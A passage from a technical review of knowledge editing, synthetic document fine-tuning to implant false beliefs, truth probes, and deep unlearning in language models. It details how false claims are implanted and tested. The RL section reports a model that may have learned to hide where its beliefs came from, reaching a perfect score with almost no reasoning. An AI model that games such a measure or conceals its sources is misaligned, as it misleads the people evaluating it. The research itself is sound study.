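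| | FictBio, answer only | FictBio, with reasoning | MQuAKE, answer only | MQuAKE, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 78.0 | 24.7 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 93.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 97.6 | 35.5 |

The model's own reasoning undid these edits, without any distracting sentence or doubtful user. On FictBio questions that require another fact as well as the new one, none of the three methods reached 5% in either mode, and on MQuAKE none reached 18%.

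A likely reason is that these methods fit the new value to a short prompt followed immediately by the answer. In a long chain of reasoning, the model writes many sentences before it answers, and any of them may bring up something it learned in training. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) describe individual cases in which another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, produced the right next token after an edit, but then returned to the outdated fact or made up an explanation to keep the story coherent. *CRANE* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that also take images. When an edit contradicts the picture, the model may reject the new fact in its written reasoning even though the edit has stored it.

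On zsRE, Ren and colleagues measured portability, their term for the share of correct answers to questions about aliases, reversed relations and other consequences of an edit. Portability was 4.4% before editing, 18.0% after a single ROME edit and 8.9% after a single AlphaEdit edit. SCR, which looks up the new fact and puts it in the prompt, reached 41.9%, though it answered 85.0% of direct questions correctly. Even with the new fact in the prompt, the model missed many of the consequences.

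Gao and colleagues got far better results by changing what the model trains on. In their method, another model first writes a short background story about each new fact, such as how the new chief executive got the job. The model under training then makes up questions that use the fact as a middle step, such as "What is the slogan of the company that this person leads?" It answers them with the story in its prompt, and a copy of the model learns to give the same answers, usually without the story in its own prompt. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

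After this training, Qwen3 answered 94.4% of FictBio's multi-step questions correctly when it reasoned in writing. On questions that combined two or three new facts, written reasoning raised its score from 71.9% to 99.0%. Most of the benefit on ordinary questions came from the stories and the copying. A version trained only on direct questions about each new fact scored 92.0%, but only 84.4% on the questions that combined several new facts.

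The trained model had more trouble with the false facts in MQuAKE, answering 89.0% of multi-step questions correctly without written reasoning and 43.6% with it. In one case it recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled this "fictional", and went back to what it had known before. Training the copy on the reasoning as well as the answers raised the score with reasoning to 83.0%. Plausibility seems to matter a good deal when a model reasons, so the older counterfactual benchmarks may make editing look worse than it would be for real updates. Implausibility alone doesn't explain the poor results of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which did even worse on the plausible facts of FictBio once the model reasoned.

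These studies used open models with at most 70 billion weights, and none tested category edits. It remains untested whether a reasoning model edited to class Siamese cats as dogs would infer that they bark or decide that someone had made a mistake.

### Which other answers should change?

Every benchmark in this section needs an answer key, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that an edit rarely determines the correct answers. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should respond to new information. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing. Edits that deny a fact leave even more possibilities. For example, an edit that removes the British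 prime minister from 10 Downing Street doesn't determine where the prime minister lives instead.

The answer key is also harder to write because rational agents with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so the right response depends on the particular model's beliefs before the edit. Most consequences are also matters of degree. If biologists report that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but few people could say by how much. Experts might disagree, and a majority vote would hide their disagreement.

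The objection applies even to benchmarks built on logical rules. RippleEdits requires Prince's mother to stay the same after an edit gives him a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Yet one of the rules that Cohen and colleagues describe for generating answers gives a person the same mother as their sibling, and applying it here would give Prince a new mother. Nicholas could instead get Prince's mother, or the two could be half-brothers, and the edit doesn't determine which. MQuAKE avoids such choices by holding every other fact in the chain fixed. As a result, one of its chains has an eighteenth-century engineer making *WALL-E* while still employed in Glasgow.

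Hase and colleagues respond by building a small world in which the right answer can be calculated. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and things, with some properties depending on others. A person's school, for example, affects the likely occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data as the standard of rationality. For a subject s, the probability of an occupation o is

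P(o | s) = Σ P(o | u) P(u | s)

where the sum runs over every school u that s might have attended. An edit to the school changes P(u | s), and the formula gives the new probability for each occupation.

They edited the transformer with a small LoRA update. When a new school should also have changed a person's most likely occupation, the transformer gave the new school every time but the right occupation only 1% of the time. Before those edits, it had agreed with the Bayesian model on 97% of the same questions. For example, one edit moved Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician", but the transformer didn't make that change.

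This is clear evidence that the edit failed to spread in that world, though the test used only one editing method and a tiny model. The calculated answer key also depends on assumptions about which facts determine which. In the formula, a person's occupation depends only on the school, but outside the experiment, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it after learning that she studied elsewhere.

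Part of the objection does not apply to TAXI. Membership in a familiar category settles many basic properties, such as whether a dog barks, without any need to estimate probabilities. The participants in Powell and colleagues' study chose the expected answers 87% of the time. The benchmark also avoids most of the doubtful cases because its questions cover only properties on the new category's list.

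In this test too, an edit can fit several possible worlds. "A Siamese is a kind of dog" could mean that the name belongs to a breed of dog, in which case a Siamese barks, or that biologists have reclassified the same animals, which would still meow. Real reclassification is usually of the second kind. Whales, for example, didn't change when people stopped calling them fish. Participants were told that properties follow the category, but a model edited with ROME or fine-tuning gets no such instruction. A model that kept "meow" might have failed to draw a consequence, or it might have kept the better-supported belief, and its consistency score would be the same in both cases.

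The ambiguity is smaller for subjects that the model knows little about. Powell and colleagues introduce their benchmark with the example of someone who learns that a korat is a cat and concludes that it has claws. The category is that person's main evidence about the animal, so it is clearly right to infer that a korat has the properties of cats. Edits that assigned categories to invented animals would test this inference fairly, but they could not show whether an edit can displace properties that a model has already learned.

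## Tests of how deeply an edited model holds the new fact

An edited model can give a new fact when asked for it directly and still fail to use it in a task that depends on it. Suppose someone changes a model's stored baking temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F. The model might answer "450" when asked for the temperature, but then write a smart-oven program that heats to 350.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference in *Believe It or Not*. They define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. A deeply held fact should affect other tasks, survive challenges and resemble a true statement in the model's internal vectors. They compared three ways of implanting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B: a prompt, AlphaEdit and synthetic document fine-tuning.

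### Synthetic document fine-tuning, step by step

Slocum and colleagues carried out the document training in five steps:

1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, thinks of ideas for each kind, and writes the documents. It then criticises and revises them.
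3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document. During training they mask the tag, so the model sees it but doesn't learn to produce it.
4. They add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They train the model to predict each next token in this mixture, using LoRA.

A typical run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Generating them cost about $80 per claim.

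Hase and colleagues object that an edit seldom determines its own consequences. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the Earth's year might change in length, or some other mechanism might preserve it. The description in the first step partly answers this objection because it can specify consequences that a one-sentence edit leaves open.

Training on thousands of documents about one claim makes a model bring up the subject elsewhere, a side effect that the tag and the web pages are meant to reduce. For example, a model trained on a claim about the ALS drug Relyvrio might mention it when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. With the tag, the model can learn the claim and also learn that such documents follow the tag. These measures reduced the stray mentions but didn't end them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025)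 examined models trained on 40,000 documents per claim, including the cake claim, and found traces of the training in their internal vectors. When the training didn't include the tag and web pages, Slocum and colleagues found such traces even while the model was processing unrelated text.

Varied documents matter most for getting a model to use the claim. In one experiment, researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many distinct prompts generated them. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that involved the claim indirectly.

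Training implanted all but the most implausible claims even when every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief. Training failed completely when it used chats in which a system prompt told the model to pretend that the claim was true. Once the researchers removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim.

### Claims and competing methods

The study used 24 claims in four grades of plausibility:

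| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | 5 | A revolt against the Assad government failed in December 2024 |
| Event before they end | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The cake claim counts as egregious. Besides the oven temperature, it includes instructions to use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

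For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 system prompts per claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the description into a single-sentence fact, then rewrote that fact as a subject with an old and a new object.

### Use of the claim in other tasks

Three tests set the model a task that the claim should affect, without asking about the claim itself:

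- Downstream tasks ask for a piece of work, such as code for a smart oven.
- Causal implications ask about a direct consequence, such as heat-safety rules in a commercial bakery.
- Fermi estimates ask for a rough calculation several steps removed, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens should wear out sooner.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer matched the false account or the true one. The prompted and document-trained models used most of the claims, though they did worse on egregious ones in downstream tasks. The AlphaEdit models mostly failed. The paper shows these results in charts without printed values, so the size of each gap is only approximate.

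AlphaEdit failed, for example, on the subtle claim that a Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a master's degree in finance should require psychology courses, the prompted and document-trained models recommended the courses and cited Marconi. The AlphaEdit model gave general arguments for both sides and never mentioned the discovery.

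The judge's instructions probably favour document training. On causal implications, the judge is told to usually count an answer that omits the false claim as fitting the true account, so a model can raise its score by mentioning the claim, which document training makes more likely. Mentioning the claim also doesn't show that a model reasoned with it. In one Fermi estimate of the yearly tuition revenue from courses that combine psychology and finance, the prompted model cited the Fibonacci effect and arrived at $23 million, while the AlphaEdit model didn't mention it and arrived at $23.4 million.

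The scores also leave out answers that the judge finds ambiguous. If F answers fit the false account and T fit the true one, the score is

F / (F + T)

A model with 30 answers of the first kind, 10 of the second and 60 unclear ones would score 75%, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model used the claim nearly every time it mattered or rarely gave a clear answer.

### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair test

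AlphaEdit requires splitting a claim such as the Kansas result into many edits, each short enough for the method but clear on its own. For example, "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is unclear because it leaves out which amendment passed. But with a longer subject, the vector at its last token also reflects the preceding words, so the edit ties the new object to the whole phrase.

Slocum and colleagues kept subjects and objects short to help the edits work. They also generated many rewordings of each edit, but this brought no consistent gain. They describe AlphaEdit as changing the first matrix of an MLP in a single layer, whereas the original method, like MEMIT, changes the second matrix and spreads the change over several layers. If their description is accurate, they tested a different and possibly weaker version.

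Their results therefore don't show how well AlphaEdit stores a single fact. They are better evidence that its edits don't carry over to the consequences of the edited facts, because Gao and colleagues found the same with single facts. A fairer comparison would use both methods to implant only the change from 350°F to 450°F, then ask only about what follows from the new temperature.

### Scrutiny, critique and debate

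Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models in several ways, most of them more demanding than the doubt prompts described earlier. In the self-scrutiny test, they used the system prompt to tell the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and to ask it to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the document-trained model's score slightly and the prompted model's substantially. The document-trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

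When the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true, it scored well on the easier tests, open questions and multiple choice, but its score fell when they also asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would have caused harm, it also did much worse than the document-trained model on subtle claims and events before the cutoff. These results are evidence that document training does more than make a model role-play.

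The critique test shows the model a text that supports the claim and asks what is false in it. Document-trained models usually failed to find the error, except for the least plausible claims. One such claim replaces Newton's law of gravity with

F = Gm₁m₂ / r³

where F is the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r, and G is a constant. The real law has r², so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter; under the false law, it would fall to an eighth. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet it correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It evidently still had the real law available, and which law it used depended on the task.

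A score on one kind of question can't establish what the model believes in general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether document training has worked is much the same problem as finding out what any model believes. It suggests that how much a belief varies with context depends mostly on what the belief is about, and less on how the model acquired it.

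In the debate test, a second model argues against the claim for four turns. The document-trained models usually kept the claim, and some tried to persuade their opponent of it. But the opponent was not always strong. In the Kansas debate, it asked how such a narrow win could have had such large legal effects but never said that the amendment had lost. Someone who sincerely believed the result could have answered its objections too.

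Detailed evidence had much more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true description, the model's belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. Unedited models were also easily swayed when the search returned the false description, so this weakness isn't specific to implanted facts. It still matters in practice because many deployed models search the web. Adding up to ten unrelated distracting clauses to a question did no harm, but that test is easier than CHED, whose added sentences contain words linked to the old fact.

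### Longer reasoning

Written reasoning undid most of the edits that Gao and colleagues made to Qwen3-32B. Slocum and colleagues used the same model to test whether facts implanted with documents would survive reasoning better. They implanted six claims, two from each grade except events after the cutoff, and lengthened the reasoning in four ways. They asked for up to 30 steps, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think for between five seconds and a full working day, and forced it to write a set number of tokens.

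None of these consistently weakened the claims. The model changed sides during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, it recalled the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, weighed this against 450°F, and chose 450°F. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself, so it doesn't show what a model would conclude if it could reason productively for much longer.

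Document training also worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones, in tests on models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Training on synthetic chats also strongly implanted the claims in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are now well behind the best available.

### Probes for truth

A model could act on a claim while still representing it internally as false. To look for this, Slocum and colleagues used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. A probe takes the vector h at the last token of a statement and computes

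p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. The researchers fitted w and b on 200 ordinary true and false statements, then applied the probe to statements about the implanted claims. They counted a success when the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

Document training and prompting both passed this test for all but the most egregious claims. But the prompted model usually abandoned its claims under scrutiny, so passing a standard probe is weak evidence of belief. The probe may detect whether a statement agrees with what is assumed to be true in the current context. It also worked less well on ordinary chat answers, where it often classified real facts as false even in the unedited model.

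Slocum and colleagues then trained a second kind of probe to catch implanted falsehoods. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents for 20 false and 20 true claims and collected 20 more facts that they had not implanted. They fitted the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. They explain that if such a probe can still tell true from false, the model may "know" the truth without showing it in its answers. The implanted true claims prevent the probe from succeeding merely by recognising which claims came from synthetic training.

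This probe detected most of the false claims. It missed all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The five later misses are weak evidence because the model had never learned what really happened, so it had no contrary fact to represent. The three earlier misses are better evidence, although some claims in that group concern obscure matters, such as the extinction of the Jedek language.

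A probe's ability to detect the new fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it either. The researchers found that the probe relied on features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also on features for whether something is normal or surprising. The generated documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have picked up their style, which more careful writing could fix.

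### One model for any claim in a tag

Document training needs a new run for every claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and put each claim in the tag before the documents about it. They trained the model only on the document text, so it learned to write as if whatever was in the tag were true. They also included true claims, empty tags and tags with irrelevant facts, to keep the model's other answers unchanged.

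The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about claims it had not trained on, Qwen3-8B scored 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase beyond the first 100 claims added about 0.1.

The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which made them easier. On false claims from two public data sets, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new claims, but the rate at which it did so without mentioning the prompt never exceeded 0.2. It had mostly learned to follow the tag while openly mentioning the prompt, so the method may work less well on stronger models.

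Sutradhar and Roger also compared the 8-billion-weight model with models trained on a single claim each. It nearly matched them on causal implications and Fermi estimates, except for events after the cutoff, but it mentioned the prompt far more often in downstream tasks. It also did worse when a question assumed the real fact. For instance, one tagged claim is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one question about it concerns ferries for viewing the city from the Atlantic.

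In the push-back test, a user twice tells the model that reliable sources contradict the claim. The tag-trained model kept the claim in 47% of conversations, far more than the unedited model with ordinary prompting (0.6%) but less than models trained on the single claim. Those single-claim models had only 10,000 documents each, a quarter as many as in Slocum and colleagues' main runs, so document training may be able to do better.

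### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tag. A judge gave a reward of 1 when an answer acted on the claim without naming the tag or prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. Belief rates rose, and the share of claims that survived push-back went from 47% to 55%.

The reward is nearly the same as the belief rate, so the higher rate is hard to interpret. The model may have come to treat the claims as its own knowledge, or it may have learned not to mention where they came from. In a run with a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 while writing almost no reasoning, which shows that the measure can be badly misleading. The final version improved on kinds of question it had not trained on, and on push-back, so it learned more than how to pass one test. The researchers warn that the higher rates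 may not reflect deeper belief.

### The Jacobian lens

As a check that the training had not directly targeted, Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a vector from a middle layer into the words that it makes more likely in the output. For a vector h at layer l, the lens computes

scores = U · norm(J h)

Here J is a matrix, fitted on ordinary text, that approximates how changes in h affect the model's final vector. The norm step rescales the result as the model would, and U converts it into a score for every token. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

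At the end of the tag, the unedited model averaged 0.534 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The tag-trained model averaged almost the same for both, with 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones. Models trained on a single claim scored 0.006 on that claim but 0.324 on the claims used for other models.

A further test makes it less clear that this result reflects belief. The researchers took simple false statements from another data set and placed them either in the tag or in an ordinary system prompt. In the tag, the count fell from 1.46 for the unedited model to at most 0.01 for the trained models. Outside the tag, it fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Training had weakened the signs of disbelief in general and almost removed them inside the tag. The model may accept whatever the tag contains, or the tag may only turn off its usual reaction to falsehood.

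The number of signs of disbelief the lens found also didn't predict which claims would survive push-back in the tag-trained model (correlation 0.03, plausible range −0.20 to 0.26). After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so claims with more signs of disbelief were less likely to survive. The lens can reveal some disbelief, but a low count doesn't show that a claim is deeply held.

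### Belief in other things that don't exist

Learning to accept one falsehood can make a model accept others. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real and 24 invented things were real, including an invented mineral called orrenite and an invented river, the Ondari. They compared the probabilities of the words "real" and "fictional" as the next word:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

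For the invented things, p averaged 0.008 in the unedited model, 0.116 in the tag-trained model and 0.343 in the models trained on a single claim. For the real things, p stayed at about 0.95 in every model. The single-claim models, which resisted push-back best, were therefore much worse than the unedited model at recognising inventions. The usual specificity tests would miss this damage because their questions are about real subjects.

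## Whether an erased fact can be deduced from the facts that remain

Suppose a model stores three facts about an invented family: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, her husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. Someone removes the first fact, so the model no longer names Wyatt when users ask about Camila's children. Users can still deduce that fact by asking the model for the other two. The example comes from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, in which Wu, Yadav and colleagues define the problem in a form that a program can check.

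### Deductive closure and minimal removal sets

The definition starts from K, the set of facts that the model holds before the removal, and R, a set of rules. One of the rules makes a woman the parent of her husband's child:

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

The sign ∧ means "and". The rule ignores stepchildren, which the study's invented families don't seem to include. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), contains every fact in K and every fact that the rules yield from it, including those that follow from earlier conclusions. Suppose a method aims to remove a target fact k and in practice removes a set of facts U. It has deeply unlearned k if

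k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In words, nobody can reach k by applying the rules to the remaining facts, K \ U.

A method could meet this standard by emptying the model. Wu and colleagues therefore also define a minimal set, U\*. Removing all of it puts the target out of reach, but removing only part of it does not. In the family example, removing the child fact alone fails because the husband and father facts yield it again. Two different sets work:

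- the child fact and the father fact
- the child fact and the husband fact

Both are minimal, because putting back the child fact restores the target directly, and putting back the other fact makes the target deducible through the rule. Removing all three facts would also work, but one of the removals would be unnecessary.

Minimal sets can differ in size. Suppose the model also stores that Xavier's wife is Camila, and a second rule derives the matching husband fact from any wife fact. Removing the child and husband facts is then no longer enough, because the husband fact can be deduced from the wife fact and combined with the father fact as before. That set must now include the wife fact too, while the set with the father fact still needs only two members.

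Wu and colleagues score a method by comparing what it removed with the minimal set that it came closest to removing:

recall = max |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

accuracy = |(K \ U\*) \ U| / |K \ U\*|

The bars denote the number of facts in a set, and the maximum is over all minimal sets. Accuracy is the fraction of facts outside the maximizing set that remain. In the example with four facts, a method that removed the child and husband facts would remove half of one minimal set and two-thirds of the other. Recall would be 0.67 and accuracy would be 1, but the target would still follow from the wife and father facts.

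Recall reaches 1 only when the rules can no longer yield the target, so a recall of 0.8 means the removal is partial and the target can still be deduced. The program cannot search every minimal set, because the general problem is too hard to compute. Instead, it works backwards from the target, picks a random fact to remove from each possible deduction, and then puts back any whose removal was unnecessary. Repeating this gave 6 to 17 different sets for more than half of the facts. Since the program may miss the best-matching set, it can understate recall but not overstate it.

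### A family of a hundred people

Wu and colleagues found real knowledge bases too incomplete for this test. For example, one might record that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. So they invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family facts and 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs), and wrote 48 rules about family relations. They then fine-tuned four models on all 700 facts.

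There were 55 targets, five for each of 11 family relations, and each run removed a single one. The study compared four methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that the model's loss on the target rises.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the target's probability relative to the original model, while limiting how far the model drifts.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the target until it overfits, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
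- Who's Harry Potter also trains such a copy, but uses it to adjust the probabilities of the next token.

Each method has a setting that controls its strength. The table shows the average accuracy that remained once recall was at least 0.8.

| | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
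| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. Even in the best result, gradient ascent on Llama 2 erased roughly 160 of the model's 700 facts to remove one. Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss. Preventing the target from being deduced is harder partly because it can require removing more than ten facts. The losses were mainly among related facts. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, over 80% of biographical facts survived, compared with about 60% of family facts.

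Wu and colleagues gave each method only the target fact, without specifying which premises to remove, so any supporting fact that disappeared did so as a side effect. The experiment shows that these side effects don't follow the logical connections between facts. It provides less evidence about how cleanly a method could remove the right premises if someone listed them.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger models did better because they represent the connections between facts better. That may be so, but for gradient ascent and NPO the smaller models also trained at twice the learning rate, which could have done extra damage. Two of the paper's ten rules for deducing that someone is a person's child are also wrong as printed, because they treat a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. The husband-and-father rule from the worked example is missing from the list, so this is probably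 a misprint. If the program used the printed rules, some of its minimal sets would be wrong.

### Real facts and uncertain premises

Outside an invented family, few facts follow from others with certainty. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a judge and took their facts from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph with over a million triples drawn mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they chose 200 targets each that the model already knew with confidence. After a removal, they tested each target as follows:

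1. They took candidate facts about the target's subject from YAGO and asked the model whether each was true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options.
2. They kept a fact if the model answered "Yes" with enough confidence.
3. They repeated this from each new entity, looking for paths of up to three facts that led to the target's object.
4. They gave the surviving facts to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly those facts alone supported the target.

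The second step measures confidence by entropy:

H = −Σ P log₂ P

where the sum runs over the probabilities P of the three options. H is 0 when the model puts everything on one option, and a fact passes if H is at most 1. That limit is loose, since a model split evenly between "Yes" and "No" has an entropy of exactly 1. The looseness is deliberate, because even weakly held facts can help someone infer the target. When the researchers required more confidence, fewer premises counted and the removals looked more successful.

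The forgetting score is the average relative fall in the judge's rating, (f − f′) / f, where f is the rating before the removal and f′ is the rating after. A score of 1 means the judge can no longer infer the target at all. For comparison, Wei and colleagues computed a score from the model's confidence in the target alone.

They tried five methods, each with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, and presented the targets either as sentences or as questions like those in the test. In all 40 combinations of model, method and format, the score was lower when the judge saw the supporting facts. The paper stresses relative drops, which exceeded 30% in more than half of the settings. Some of these drops started from scores near zero, as when one method on Llama went from 0.027 to 0.007. Others were substantial, such as SCRUB's drop on the same model from 0.959 on the target alone to 0.658 with the supporting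 facts.

Runs with high scores usually did heavy damage to the model's other knowledge. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the targets with ordinary training on other facts, reached 0.904 on Llama but left only 17.5% of the model's answers about nearby facts unchanged. Among the runs that left at least 80% of those answers unchanged, the best score was 0.585, for NPO with LoRA on Llama.

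The format of the targets mattered as much as the method. No method scored above 0.076 on Llama when the targets were sentences, but several did far better when they were questions. However, training on questions directly taught the model to stop answering "Yes" to questions like those in the test, so some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in how the model answers such questions.

One target was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After the removal, the model's entropy on this fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127, just past the limit. The model still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts. The inference is a sensible guess rather than a deduction, because the firm could be known for another building the company owns.

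The judge's task is also easier than a real questioner's. The judge is given the target and only has to rate how well the evidence supports it, and the search for evidence is given the endpoint of each path. Someone who didn't know the answer would have to pick out the right path from many others. On the other hand, YAGO doesn't contain every fact stored in a model, so the search can miss real paths.

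The ratings themselves seem sound. The judge's scores correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets, for which the researchers hid some facts to vary the strength of the evidence. Where the scores differed, the judge had sometimes found ways to deduce the target that the students missed in sets of 50 to 100 facts, and had sometimes overlooked an inference with several steps.

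### Removing the cheapest set of premises

If removing the target fact isn't enough, the obvious remedy is to remove its supporting facts as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the YAGO work, looks for the smallest set of supporting facts to remove so that the target can't be deduced. Its example is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, characters in the *Harry Potter* novels, are siblings. A model that has lost this fact may still retain the facts that Arthur is their father and Molly is their mother.

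The method, DUMIC, first searches for paths between the target fact's subject and object. It prompts the model for facts about Ron, then about each person named in the answers, and so on. It also uses a Jacobian lens to find names active in the middle layers but absent from the written answer. For each name found in either way, it prompts the model to say whether a relation exists. A second language model then discards any path whose facts don't together support the target fact. DUMIC also drops facts that the model fails to confirm in a multiple-choice question.

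What remains is a network of facts, and the last step cuts it. A cut is a set of facts C that includes at least one fact from every path. The method chooses the cut with the lowest total

Σ u(t)

where the sum runs over the facts t in C, and u(t) is the model's confidence in each. The same calculation finds the cheapest set of roads to close so that no route joins two towns.

The Weasley example has two paths with two facts each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.7 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.95 that she is Ginny's. The cut with the lowest total confidence removes Arthur's link to Ginny (0.7) and Molly's link to Ron (0.8), and the model keeps the other two facts. Choosing the cut this way assumes that the facts held with the most confidence are the ones most worth keeping.

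Wang and colleagues extracted 4,122 facts from the seven novels. For each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, they chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. Removing every supporting fact the search found would erase 516 facts in addition to the targets on Qwen and 539 on Gemma. The minimum cut added only 136 on Qwen and 132 on Gemma.

Their forgetting score doesn't use a judge's rating, so its values aren't comparable with those from YAGO. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, it scores the relative fall in the model's lowest confidence in any of those facts. The second measure is the share of nearby facts, outside the supporting network, on which the model's answer stays the same. The table gives both measures for gradient ascent and for a version of NPO that also trains on facts to be kept.

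| | Forgetting, Qwen | Nearby facts, Qwen | Forgetting, Gemma | Nearby facts, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| NPO, every supporting fact | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| NPO, minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Gradient ascent, targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Gradient ascent, every supporting fact | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
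| Gradient ascent, minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

With NPO on Qwen, the cut achieved most of the forgetting that came from removing every supporting fact, and it lost under 6 points on nearby facts. On Gemma, it recovered only about a third of the difference in forgetting, though it avoided most of the damage. One reason may be that the search found fewer of Gemma's paths, and the cut can't block paths that weren't found. For Gemma, the search kept 1,376 valid paths, compared with 2,794 found by searching the graph built from the books. For Qwen, the numbers were 2,618 and 3,197.

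The perfect 1.000 for gradient ascent on Gemma is a sign of collapse. The model no longer gave its earlier answer about any nearby fact, and its score on a test of written reasoning fell from 0.814 to zero. Because a wrong answer counts as a broken path, a model that gets everything wrong gets a perfect forgetting score. That score should therefore be read alongside the measure of nearby facts, just as a robustness score on CHED should be read alongside a test of general ability.

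Gradient ascent on the targets alone already scored about 0.8 on Qwen, which is surprisingly high given that the training left out the supporting facts. The 100 targets were well-connected facts about the same characters, so many of them could probably be used to deduce one another.

Part of the cut's advantage comes from more training. To check this, Wang and colleagues enlarged the target-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, the same size as the set with the cut. Forgetting with NPO rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about halfway to the 0.883 reached with the cut. Across the five methods tested, the extra examples alone account for between a third and three-quarters of the improvement. The rest seems to come from choosing the right facts. However, the cut always preserved fewer nearby facts in this comparison.

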